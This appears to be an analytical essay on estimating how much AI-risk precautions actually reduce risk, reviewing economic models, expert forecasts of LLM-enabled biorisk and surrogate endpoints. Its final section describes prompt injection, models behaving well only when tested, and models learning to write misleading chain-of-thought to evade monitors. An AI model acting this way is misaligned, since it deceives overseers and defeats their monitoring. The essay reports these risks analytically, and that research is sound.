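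### What goes wrong without an efficacy estimate

A costly measure that does little to reduce risk can look worthwhile when people compare its cost with the whole expected loss instead of the part it would prevent. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* takes this shortcut. Its author guesses that the chance of human extinction from AI in the next ten years is about 1%, notes that 1% is an ordinary probability, and concludes that this kind of uncertainty justifies "heavy-handed regulatory oversight". The conclusion may be right, but the essay doesn't estimate how much of the 1% such oversight would remove.

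When the risk seems low, people make the opposite mistake and dismiss cheap, effective measures. Lewis has heard people say that working on a risk they put at only 1 in 10,000 would mean falling for Pascal's wager. Even at that risk, a $1 billion measure that removed 5% of it would be worth $16.5 billion.

The omission also encourages people to apply one threshold to every measure. The costs and efficacies below are invented to illustrate how much the break-even probability can differ between measures.

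| Measure | Cost | Efficacy | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research programme | $10 billion | 2% | 0.015% |
| Licensing | $200 billion | 5% | 0.12% |
| Pause | $5 trillion | 10% | 1.5% |

Someone who puts the baseline risk at 1% should support the research and the licensing but oppose the pause. If the pause would remove 30% of the risk, its threshold falls to 0.5% and they should support it. If licensing would remove only 0.5% of the risk, its threshold rises to 1.2% and they should oppose it.

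Disagreements about efficacy can look like disagreements about risk. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive warrants urgent research and precautions. It does not specify the precautions. One commenter disputed the 1% at length, but he also said that safety work would be a poor investment even if the figure were right, because nobody can usefully study a technology that does not yet exist. Much of the exchange that followed was about the 1%, although persuading him of that figure would not have changed his mind about safety work.

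Suppose two legislators both put the baseline risk at 5% and are considering a licensing law that would cost $500 billion. One expects the law to remove 2% of that risk, which is worth $3.3 trillion, and votes for it. The other expects it to remove only 0.2%, worth $330 billion, because developers will move abroad, and votes against it. Evidence about whether developers will relocate would help them more than further evidence about how dangerous AI is.

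People with very different forecasts can also agree on policy. A pessimist who puts the baseline risk at 20% and the law's expected efficacy at 0.1% should vote for it, and so should an optimist who puts them at 0.5% and 4%, because both value the law at $660 billion. Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, brought together writers who expect AI to transform the world within a decade and writers who expect gradual change, and found substantial agreement about policy priorities.

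### Whether the probabilities are good enough to use

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to any use of AI extinction forecasts in policy. They consider three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can use records of similar past events, but there are none for extinction by AI. Astronomers can combine records of thousands of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate the rate of large ones, but AI has no comparable theory. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, with a median of 3%. The median among superforecasters was 0.38%.

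Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records cannot show which forecasters to trust. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would outscore the second. A forecaster who reports every one-in-a-million risk as 1% could therefore have an excellent record. They also argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

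How much the forecasts' unreliability matters depends on what the measure costs. If efficacy is 5%, a $1 trillion measure breaks even at a baseline risk of 0.6%, which is within the range of expert forecasts, so the forecasts cannot settle whether it is justified. A $10 billion measure with the same efficacy breaks even at 0.006%, far below the whole range. But both calculations assume the 5%, and estimates of efficacy are no better supported by past cases than the forecasts are. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), describing the consequences of AI policies as uncertain "not just in magnitude but also in direction".

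Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that numbers are clearer than words such as "negligible", and that changes in them are informative. Metaculus forecasters put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at about 70% by February 11, 2022, two weeks before the invasion. This is a good example of forecasting without an obvious reference class, but the question was resolved within months, and forecasts of extinction cannot be scored that way.

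Hickman's sharper point is about whether Narayanan and Kapoor are consistent. They claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, and she asks by how much. A reader of their essay similarly wondered how they could be confident about the effect of restrictions when the risk itself was so uncertain. Their claim is an estimate that restrictions have negative efficacy, so doubts about forecasting apply to it too.

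They recommend preferring policies that help whatever the risk turns out to be, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. If a policy's other benefits cover its cost, it is justified at any probability of catastrophe. This approach gives less guidance on expensive measures, because rejecting one on cost grounds also implies a view of p × e. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan address efficacy more directly, contending that limiting who can obtain powerful AI would gain a few months at most, since openly available models are only months behind the best ones. That objection applies even if p(doom) is 50%.

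### The need for a causal estimate

One reader of the 2024 essay raised a different problem, that policymakers need to know what an intervention would cause, which p(doom) does not measure. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course for Earth, people would probably try to deflect it, so a forecast that allowed for their efforts might put the probability of an impact close to zero, even though someone would still need to deflect the asteroid. Forecasters can leave human action out of an asteroid forecast, but not out of an AI forecast, because without human action there is no AI. It is also hard to imagine companies improving their systems without making them safer, since customers want products that do what they are told. The reader concluded that the probabilities are useless because there is no clear "no-mitigation" case to compare against.

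The criticism applies to most published figures because, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes, each estimate already includes a personal view of how well governments will cope. But a policymaker needs only two forecasts, the risk if a licensing bill passes and the risk if it fails, and not an estimate for a world without any safety work. Both forecasts should assume that companies do their ordinary engineering. The difference between them is the absolute risk reduction. Both would still be guesses, and the second depends on what legislators would do instead.

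*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes an adjustment of this kind. It studies whether rival states would keep an agreement on AI, so it needs an estimate of the risk without coordination. Survey answers allow for the possibility of coordination, so the paper reasons that the risk without it is presumably higher and treats 10% as a reasonable minimum. Under its other assumptions, a state would break the agreement only if it thought it would then have at least a 74% chance of winning the race. The calculation again depends on an assumption about efficacy, that the agreement works if both sides keep it.

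Waiting to see what happens would not settle such claims either, because, as Sienicki and Sienicki warn, a good outcome after an intervention does not show that the intervention prevented harm. They propose studying intermediate steps, such as whether people detect hazardous behaviour in time and how often intervention succeeds once they have. The probabilities of these steps have to be multiplied. If monitors would catch half of the dangerous cases in time, and shutting the system down would avert catastrophe in a fifth of those, the efficacy is 10%. Counting only the success rate after detection would give 20%.

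## What economic models of AI risk assume about efficacy

Nobody has yet seen a precaution avert an AI catastrophe, so economists who calculate how much to spend on precautions have to assume how much that spending reduces the risk. This assumption affects their answers as much as the probability of catastrophe does, but it gets much less attention when others cite the results.

### Jones's risk function

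Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, imagines a typical American who divides her income between consumption and reducing AI risk. AI may kill everyone once, at the end of a period of T years. If she and everyone else spend a share x of their income on safety each year until then, the probability of extinction is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0 · exp(−αNx).

Here δ0 is the baseline risk, or the risk if nobody spends anything, and φ (phi) is the share of that risk that spending can remove. The first term is the part of the risk that spending cannot reduce, and the second is the part that shrinks as spending grows. N is the number of people, and α sets how quickly the second term shrinks.

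Since α is hard to interpret directly, Jones derives it from ξ (xi), the share of the removable risk that would disappear if the country spent one full year's GDP on safety. This makes αN equal to −T × ln(1 − ξ), and the efficacy of the spending is then

e = φ × (1 − (1 − ξ)^(xT)),

where xT is the total spent, in years of GDP. Each further year's GDP removes the same share, ξ, of whatever removable risk is left. (Other forms of diminishing returns are possible and would give different answers.)

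In the baseline case, δ0 is 1%, φ and ξ are both 0.5, and T is ten years. Spending one year's GDP would then remove half of the removable half of the risk, lowering it from 1% to 0.75%. Jones values a life at $10 million, about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. With these values, he finds it best to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%, an efficacy of 33%.

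He then changes one assumption at a time. The last column below follows from his figures for the remaining risk.

| Assumption changed | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Remaining risk | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8 | 0.67% | 33% |
| φ = 0.2 | 5.9 | 0.93% | 7% |
| φ = 0.8 | 20.8 | 0.39% | 61% |
| ξ = 0.2 | 7.2 | 0.93% | 7% |
| ξ = 0.8 | 12.5 | 0.57% | 43% |
| δ0 = 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% | 22% |
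| δ0 = 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% | 40% |

Halving the baseline risk roughly halves the best level of spending, and so does lowering ξ from 0.5 to 0.2. Raising ξ to 0.8 also reduces spending a little, because less money is then needed. The baseline risk, δ0, and the share of it that spending can remove, φ, affect the result only through their product. Someone who thinks the risk is 10% but that money can remove only a twentieth of it should therefore spend as much as someone who thinks the risk is 1% and that money can remove half.

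Jones assumed the values of φ and ξ rather than measuring them. ξ seems very hard to measure, because a year of American GDP is about $28 trillion. Spending on reducing catastrophic AI risk was about $50 million in 2020, less than 1/500,000 of that, according to an estimate cited in *The Economics of p(doom)*.

### The simulations

To allow for uncertainty, Jones repeated the calculation ten million times with random values. He drew uniformly from 0 to 2% for δ0, 0 to 1 for φ and 0 to 0.99 for ξ, and he also varied the value of life and the length of the period. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%.

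These figures come from the March 2025 version. The draft Jones circulated that January has the same 15.8%, 8.1% and 33.1% but is worded more confidently. Both versions include a rough estimate of 1.8% of GDP, based on a guess that 1% more spending would lower the probability of extinction by 0.01%. In January he called spending at least that much "likely optimal", and in March he wrote that it "could be optimal". He also added a reminder to the introduction that willingness to pay has to be multiplied by the effectiveness of the spending.

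The 8.1% figure is the mean of the best budgets in ten million cases, in each of which the planner knows φ and ξ. A real government has to choose one budget without knowing them, and the best single budget need not equal that mean. The uniform distribution of φ between 0 and 1 is a strong assumption, because it leaves only a 1% chance that φ is below 0.01. Someone who cannot tell whether money would remove half of the risk, a twentieth or a two-hundredth would give low values more weight, and the best budget would then be zero in more of the cases.

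Policy discussions of these results tend to omit such details. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture given at the University of Tasmania, cites Jones's figures of 1% and "above 8 per cent" of GDP but mentions neither φ nor ξ. Its formula assumes that mitigation lowers the risk, without specifying by how much. It also repeats Jones's comparison with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. The comparison helps to show how much people will pay to avoid death, but it doesn't show how well AI safety funding would work, since closing much of the economy to slow a virus is a very different measure.

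### When spending nothing is best

The model recommends no spending when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. When spending is zero, a small increase lowers the risk at the rate αN × φ × δ0. If V is the value of a life at the end of the period, in years of income, the first dollar is worth spending only if

αN × φ × δ0 × V > 1.

When ξ is small, αN is approximately ξ × T. The remaining factors, φ × δ0 × V, make up what Jones calls the willingness to pay, which is the expected value of the lives that the removable part of the risk could take. The best level of spending is therefore zero when

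ξ × T × willingness to pay < 1.

In the baseline case V is about 120 years of income, less than 180 because a 40-year-old will have lived ten of her remaining years by the time the risk arrives and because Jones discounts the future slightly. The willingness to pay is 0.5 × 1% × 120, or 0.6 years of income, so the left-hand side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If either φ or ξ is five times smaller, the left-hand side falls to 0.6 and the planner should spend nothing. If the baseline risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, it falls to 0.3.

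The approximation is rough when ξ is as large as 0.5. Without it, the baseline value is about 4.2, and spending stops being worthwhile once φ drops below about 12% or ξ below about 15%. Many people who doubt that money can make AI safe would choose values below these thresholds.

### Whether the baseline result adds up

The baseline result seems to fail a simple check. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of income and lowers the risk by 0.33 percentage points. If a life is worth 120 years of income, that reduction is worth about 0.4 years of income. The recommended spending therefore costs roughly four times its benefit, and the planner would do better to spend nothing.

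The likely cause is that the risk function counts ten years of spending, but the model subtracts the lost consumption as if it lasted only one year. If the cost covers all ten years, T drops out of the condition, which becomes ξ × willingness to pay < 1. The baseline value is then 0.3 (or 0.42 without the approximation), and optimal spending is zero. With φ and ξ at 0.5, spending would be justified only once baseline risk reached about 2.4%. By a rough estimate, optimal spending would also be zero in most of the simulated cases. In the abstract of the 2025 book-chapter version, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most cases. If this check is right, that conclusion holds only with higher efficacy or higher risk than he assumes.

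AI safety may still be a good investment, depending largely on how well the first few billion dollars work. Jones makes a pessimistic assumption about this. With his baseline values, the first $1 billion removes about 0.001% of the risk. If the risk is 1% and the stakes are $3.3 quadrillion, the return is about $400 million, which is less than the cost. Kosonen's calculation for AI assumed that $1 billion would remove 1% of the risk, about 800 times as much, which would return $330 billion. Neither efficacy figure comes from data. Even a government that was certain the baseline risk was 1% would make opposite decisions depending on which figure it used.

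### Paying for a complete cure

*The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, has no equivalent of φ or ξ. Its maximum tolerable risk of 0.28% comes from comparing a world without transformative AI with a world in which such AI takes over most decisions. If the AI's goals match humanity's, the economy grows by 30% a year. If they do not, everyone dies at once and welfare is zero. The planner is indifferent when

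(1 − p) × welfare with safe AI = welfare without AI,

and 0.28% is the value of p that solves this equation in the baseline case. (One sentence in the paper gives 0.0028%, apparently because the proportion 0.0028 acquired a percentage sign.) The result is very sensitive to how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If it loses value somewhat more slowly than in the baseline, the tolerable risk rises to 45%, and if more slowly still, the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction. If it loses value faster than in the baseline, the tolerable risk falls to about 0.001%.

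Growiec and Prettner then suppose that nobody can stop AI development and calculate how much society should pay for safety. They compare risky AI with AI that is certain to be safe but requires people to give up a share of their consumption every year, forever. Assuming 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, they find that people should give up as much as 87.5% of consumption to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. If the risk is instead a 1% chance of immediate extinction and then a 1% chance 50 years later, people should still give up at least 10%.

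They associate this last case with Yann LeCun, an AI scientist who puts p(doom) below 0.01%. But the case describes a risk of about 2% after AI has taken over, and their illustration of LeCun's view gives a takeover only a 0.5% chance. The 10% is therefore not what someone with his overall estimate should pay today.

The price is for removing the whole risk, so the calculation assumes 100% efficacy. Under the same assumptions about welfare and growth, removing only part of the risk is worth much less. If the risk is 10%, a programme that removed a tenth of it would be worth about 20% of consumption a year, one that removed a hundredth about 2.3%, and one that removed a thousandth about 0.2%.

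Even 0.2% of consumption is far more than the world spends on AI safety, so Growiec and Prettner may be right that the world spends too little. But their calculation cannot establish this without evidence that a programme costing 0.2% of consumption would remove a thousandth of the risk. Jones's model can at least incorporate such evidence.

### A package with an assumed effect

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, start with specific measures. They propose that the US government fund a ten-year package of precautions against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. The AI part pays for research on making powerful systems do what people intend, on understanding how neural networks work, and on the rules and institutions that should govern AI. They estimate that the whole package would cost less than $400 billion, including at most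 $10 billion for AI.

Shulman and Thornley count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least five billion people. For the baseline risk, they use estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these give about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant.

They expect the package to lower the ten-year risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, and they think 0.5 points is a better estimate. Against their baseline risk of 1.85%, these reductions are efficacies of about 5% and 27%. They say they lack room to defend the claim fully and offer an illustration instead. They ask the reader to imagine an enormous set of worlds that resemble ours but differ in everything we are uncertain about. They claim the package would prevent a global catastrophe within the decade in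 at least one of every thousand worlds. On their baseline, 18 or 19 of every thousand would otherwise suffer one.

The illustration makes the size of the claim easier to judge, but it gives no independent reason to believe it, so it should not persuade readers who doubt that the measures would work. Those who already expect the measures to work will find one in a thousand modest.

Shulman and Thornley allow for some error. Lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, discounted at 7% a year for ten years, that is worth $646 billion. The package breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 points, which is a required efficacy of about 3.3%. If it lowers the risk by 0.5 points, and we use a higher value of life and a lower discount rate, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

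They do not divide the 0.1 points among nuclear war, pandemics and AI, so the result for the package does not show that the AI spending is worthwhile. But the same method can be used to test that spending separately. Ord's 10% a century is about 1.05% a decade, and $10 billion breaks even if it lowers that risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, which is a required efficacy of about 0.15%. The AI spending easily exceeds this threshold under Kosonen's assumption but falls short under Jones's baseline curve, where $10 billion removes only about 0.012% of the risk.

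Even when the baseline risk comes from history, economic models still have to assume how well an intervention works. Shulman and Thornley argue that their pandemic measures would be worth funding just to prevent pandemics as bad as Covid-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Such pandemics have happened about once a century, and the measures would have to cut the annual risk from 1% to 0.8%. Shulman and Thornley think this is easily achievable, and there is at least some experience with pandemic vaccines and surveillance to test that assumption.

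### Risk and efficacy vary together

Jones independently draws the baseline risk and φ, the share of that risk that spending can remove. In his simulations, spending can therefore remove as large a share of the risk, on average, in a very dangerous world as in a mildly dangerous one. This matters most in a further simulation, where he raises the maximum baseline risk from 2% to 10% and leaves the range of φ unchanged. Average optimal spending rises from 8.1% to 20.7% of GDP. If φ fell in the same proportion as the risk rose, the average would stay at 8.1%, because the two affect optimal spending only through their product.

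The probability of catastrophe and the efficacy of intervention may well move in opposite directions. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives reasons to expect that AI will be hard to align with human goals, including that developers may get only one attempt and that competition leaves them little time. Both would raise the risk and leave safety researchers less chance of reducing it.

Multiplying the average risk by the average efficacy then exaggerates the benefit, as it did for the research programme that would remove a larger share of the risk if AI proved easy to control. The error can be larger. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, one where the baseline risk is 2% and a measure would remove 50% of it, and another where the baseline risk is 50% and the measure would remove 1% of it. Multiplying the average risk of 26% by the average efficacy of 25.5% gives a reduction of 6.6 percentage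 points. The true expected reduction is 0.75 points, the average of 1 point in the first world and 0.5 points in the second. With stakes of $3.3 quadrillion, multiplying the averages would appear to justify spending up to $219 trillion on a measure worth about $25 trillion.

The average of p × e equals the average of p times the average of e, plus the covariance of p and e. The covariance is negative when efficacy tends to be low where risk is high, and in this example it is about −5.9 percentage points.

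Evidence of higher risk can therefore make a measure less valuable. If new evidence showed that we are in the 50% world, the expected reduction would fall from 0.75 to 0.5 points. The same evidence would strengthen the case for a measure whose efficacy does not depend on how hard AI is to control, such as not building the system.

Risk and efficacy can also rise together. Shulman and Thornley worry that companies and countries racing to build advanced AI will cut corners. If carelessness is the main source of danger, simple rules may help most in the riskiest world. If the measure removed 50% of the risk in the 50% world and 1% in the 2% world, the true reduction would be 12.5 points, almost twice the 6.6 points obtained by multiplying average risk by average efficacy.

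A simulation can account for the link between risk and efficacy by first sampling a reason why AI is dangerous, then choosing a risk (p) and an efficacy (e) that fit it. Shulman and Thornley's imagined worlds do something similar. Each world has its own level of danger and its own response to the package, so the share of worlds in which the package prevents a catastrophe is the average of p × e. Their figure for that share, at least one in a thousand, is still their own judgement.

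## How efficacy is estimated when no catastrophe has been observed

Measuring a precaution's efficacy directly would require many copies of the world. Researchers would take the precaution in half of them and compare the number of catastrophes in each half. NunoSempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, starts from this impossible experiment and reviews ten ways of judging how much a project reduces existential risk. He wrote the review for SoGive, an organisation that evaluates grants.

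He rules out randomised trials for that reason. He also rules out Shapley values, a method of dividing credit among contributors, which would need even more copies of the world. Natural experiments, in which circumstances happen to split similar cases into two groups, would help, but he thinks they are unlikely to occur. He also rejects impact rubrics, which are checklists that award points for observable achievements. They are easy to use, but a project with twice the points is not necessarily twice as valuable, and it may be less valuable than a lower-scoring one if the checklist gives too little weight to what matters most. He has little enthusiasm for copying other funders, who have their own constraints and beliefs.

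The remaining methods all rely on judgement to some degree. NunoSempere recommends estimating intermediate outputs and setting rough thresholds for accepting or rejecting a project. He gives a "maybe" to direct estimates of the risk removed and to comparisons between projects, and he accepts expert intuition in moderation.

### Asking experts

The quickest way to estimate efficacy is to ask experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* covered the severity of each risk, who is vulnerable to it and who is responsible for it, but not how well particular mitigations work. It proposes studying that separately.

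*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed experts on how far they agreed that each measure would be effective in four areas of risk, and had them pick their ten preferred measures. Agreement was strong in every area for sharing safety incident reports and security information, while opinions on advanced information security and on banning high-stakes uses were mixed. A regulator could use the ranking to decide where to start, but it gives no value for e, because an expert who strongly agrees that incident reporting is effective may think it removes 1% of the risk or 40%. Turning the agreement scores into percentages would repeat the mistake NunoSempere finds in rubrics.

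Researchers can estimate a measure's efficacy by asking people to estimate the risk with the measure and without it. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) did this for biological threats in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028.

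In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.25% when the experts were told to suppose that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% when they were also told to suppose that two precautions were in place. First, AI companies would have to keep private the weights of their leading models, which are the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Because the public could still use the models, the companies would also protect them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals. Second, the law would require suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

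Together the precautions remove 0.85 of the 1.25 percentage points, an efficacy of 68%. Measured against only the 0.95 points of risk that AI adds, the reduction is 89%. The 68% is for the whole package, so it does not show what the AI companies' part would achieve without the DNA screening. It also applies only if AI gives half of non-experts this ability. If the chance of that is 10%, the scenario contributes only 0.085 points to the expected reduction. The institute's threshold for a catastrophe, the death of a tenth of humanity, is about 8,000 times higher than the 100,000 deaths in this epidemic.

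The experts have forecast related questions poorly, and their errors have not all been in the same direction. Most participants expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and a partner organisation found that OpenAI's o3 model could already do so by April 2025.

A randomised trial of whether LLMs help novices with laboratory work revealed the other error. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 people eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use LLMs. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many people would complete all three core tasks.

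| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' estimates were the least accurate, although they knew most about the work. The actual percentages correspond to five people out of 76 and four out of 77, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. It also tested models from mid-2025. The trial is still relevant to efficacy because a safeguard on an AI model can remove only the risk that the model adds, so it removes less if that risk is smaller than experts suppose.

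When 65 of the forecasters answered a second survey after seeing the results, 26 had lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak, 30 had not changed it and nine had raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the estimates were closer together than before. This may mean they had learned something from the trial, but they had also seen one another's forecasts, which can make estimates converge without making them more accurate.

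### Splitting the threat into steps

A causal model splits one hard question into several easier ones. Stewart and Mueller, for example, multiplied a bomber's chances of getting past each layer of airport security. With such a model, an analyst can estimate a safeguard's efficacy by changing the probability of the step it acts on and recalculating the overall probability.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) presents a model of this kind for attacks in which one person or a very small group releases an engineered virus. Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, drew on past cases, interviews with specialists and a forecasting survey. He estimates that the annual probability of an epidemic from such an attack is about 0.15% today, and that it would rise to about 1.05% if AI could coach novices through the laboratory work and help them plan,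 and no safeguards were added. His central estimates for that second case are below.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would get past other obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Annual probability of an epidemic | 0.24% | 0.69% | 0.21% |

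The last row multiplies the four above it and then a 20% chance that a release starts an epidemic. The three groups add up to 1.14%, slightly above Righetti's own figure because he simulates a range of values for each step. (His table describes the third row as the share of people whom the authorities would stop, but his totals come out only if it is the share who get through.)

Suppose a precaution halves the 20%, perhaps because health authorities contain outbreaks faster. Every attack has to pass through that step, so the total also halves, to 0.57%, and the efficacy is 50%. The efficacy would be the same even if Righetti's estimate of the number of potential attackers were badly wrong, because the other steps cancel out.

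An equally strong safeguard on AI models achieves less, because some people could have made a virus without any help. If companies refuse help to half of the people who would misuse it, those people would have the success rates Righetti gives for a world without AI help, which are 20%, 1% and 0.1%. The average rates become 30%, 6% and 0.55%, and the total falls to 0.67%, an efficacy of 41%.

If 60% of the people who meet a refusal get the same help from another model with weaker safeguards, only a fifth of potential attackers lose that help. The total is then 0.95%, and the efficacy drops to 16%. If everyone who met a refusal found another source, the efficacy would be zero.

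Attackers might also respond by giving up. Righetti assumes that AI help doubles the share of science graduates and of other people who would try an attack, since an attack looks more attractive when it is more likely to work. If refusals also undid half of that increase, and nobody switched to another model, the total would be 0.55% and the efficacy 52%. The same refusal rate therefore gives an efficacy from 16% to 52%, depending on behaviour that nobody has measured. Righetti warns that such interactions are hard to measure and that leaving them out can make the risk look much too small.

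His figures are very uncertain. The 90% range for the 1.05% estimate is 0.15% to about 13%. Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model and arrived at a similar median, 0.6%, but they had read his draft first, which may have anchored them. Their uncertainty grew with each further assumption, from about a factor of ten for the number of capable people to a factor of 1,000 for expected deaths. Because efficacy is a ratio, it is less affected by this uncertainty than the absolute risk reduction, p × e, which a government has to compare with the cost.

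A causal model also covers only the routes to catastrophe that its author includes. Righetti deliberately leaves out states and well-resourced groups, and a safeguard that stops a lone novice may do nothing to stop them.

### Borrowing figures from elsewhere

When an event has never happened, analysts can estimate its effects from similar events that have. Righetti had no deliberate epidemic to study, so he used natural epidemics to estimate how many people one would be likely to kill, drawing on sources that include a history going back to 1600. Most of the estimates he compared implied an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowered the average to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million, so the result depended on how he treated a few extreme cases.

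An analogy can also supply an efficacy figure. The analyst measures how much a safety rule reduced the accident rate in another industry and assumes that a similar rule for AI would produce the same percentage fall. This works only if the two rules act on similar causes. Righetti compares targeted AI safeguards to mandatory seat belts, which made driving safer without banning cars. The comparison is a reasonable argument for proportionate rules, but the efficacy of seat belts would be a poor guide to that of AI safeguards. Car crashes are common enough for engineers to count the deaths and improve the belt, whereas no AI catastrophe has been observed. AI safeguards must also work against people who may well look for a way around them when a chatbot refuses a request.

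*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped produce, notes that AI companies' safety frameworks typically lack explicit numerical risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation and nuclear power. An analyst who borrows a percentage reduction from those industries therefore has no stated level of AI risk to apply it to. For pauses, the closest precedents are treaties that restricted other technologies, and they raise the same doubt about how similar the cases are.

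### Measuring something nearer

Researchers who cannot observe a catastrophe can still measure intermediate outcomes. NunoSempere suggests counting research papers, insights, policy engagement and mentoring, with an adjustment for quality. Some of these outputs allow a fair comparison. For example, a fellowship programme could compare the quality of later work by applicants just above and just below its admission cut-off.

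The hard part is converting output into a change in risk. To decide whether ten good papers reduce risk more than one meeting with a minister, an evaluator has to estimate their relative effects, again by judgement.

Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how a laboratory result would change their estimates of outbreak risk. If a repeat of the laboratory trial found that 25% of novices with LLMs completed the tasks, against 5% without, the median forecast of a large outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. By these forecasts, a safeguard that brought the success rate back down from 25% to 5% would cut novices' success by 80% but the outbreak risk by only about 57%. Reporting the 80% as the safeguard's efficacy would overstate it, and even the 57% relies on forecasters who had misjudged the first trial.

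### The surrogate problem

In medicine, a surrogate is a measurement that stands in for the outcome doctors care about. Doctors use blood pressure as a surrogate for stroke because they can measure it much sooner. But a treatment may improve the surrogate and make the outcome worse.

This happened with drugs for heart attack survivors. Many survivors have extra, irregular heartbeats, and doctors hoped that suppressing them would prevent sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this by giving encainide, flecainide or a placebo to patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed. The researchers stopped this part of the trial early. After an average of ten months, Journal Watch reports, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

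The risk of death was 8.3% with the drugs and 3.5% without them, so their efficacy against death was about −140%. The drugs had worked in every patient if judged by their effect on heartbeats. Tracking non-fatal heart trouble would not have revealed the problem either, because it was equally common in both groups. The excess deaths came from disturbed heart rhythms and from shock after a further heart attack, and the researchers could not explain how the drugs caused them.

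A surrogate is a reliable guide only if the treatment affects the outcome through the surrogate and in no other important way. A drug that steadies the heartbeat may also harm a damaged heart in ways that measuring the heartbeat does not show. Researchers found the harm only by counting deaths, and there have been no AI catastrophes to count.

The trial's measurement was good, but *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors went on to apply it to patients with quite different heart conditions, without direct evidence. Likewise, an efficacy figure for one AI model, one group of users and one kind of attack is not direct evidence of efficacy for other models, users or attacks.

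### Better scores on AI safety tests

AI companies test whether their models refuse dangerous requests, resist manipulation and behave as intended. The scores are surrogates for harm in the world, and some have improved. Bengio and colleagues report that prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads so that it does something its user did not ask for, has become less successful. Their figures, which come from AI developers, give the share of attacks that succeeded within ten attempts against major models released between May 2024 and August 2025. The share fell over that period but was still relatively high at the end.

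A fall in that rate is encouraging, but it is not a direct measure of efficacy. Developers train models against attacks they already know, and attackers keep finding others. Members of the public submitted over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models to one project. A real attacker may also make far more than ten attempts. A model that independently resists each attempt 99% of the time has about a 90% chance of withstanding ten attempts, but less than a 1% chance of withstanding 500.

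According to Bengio and colleagues, models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use, so a model may behave well only during tests. A closer parallel to the heart drugs involves a model's "chain of thought", the written reasoning it produces before answering. Some developers monitor this reasoning for signs of harmful plans. If they then train the model to produce harmless-looking reasoning, it can learn to write misleading reasoning. The training would improve the monitored sign while leaving any harmful behaviour in place and harder to detect.

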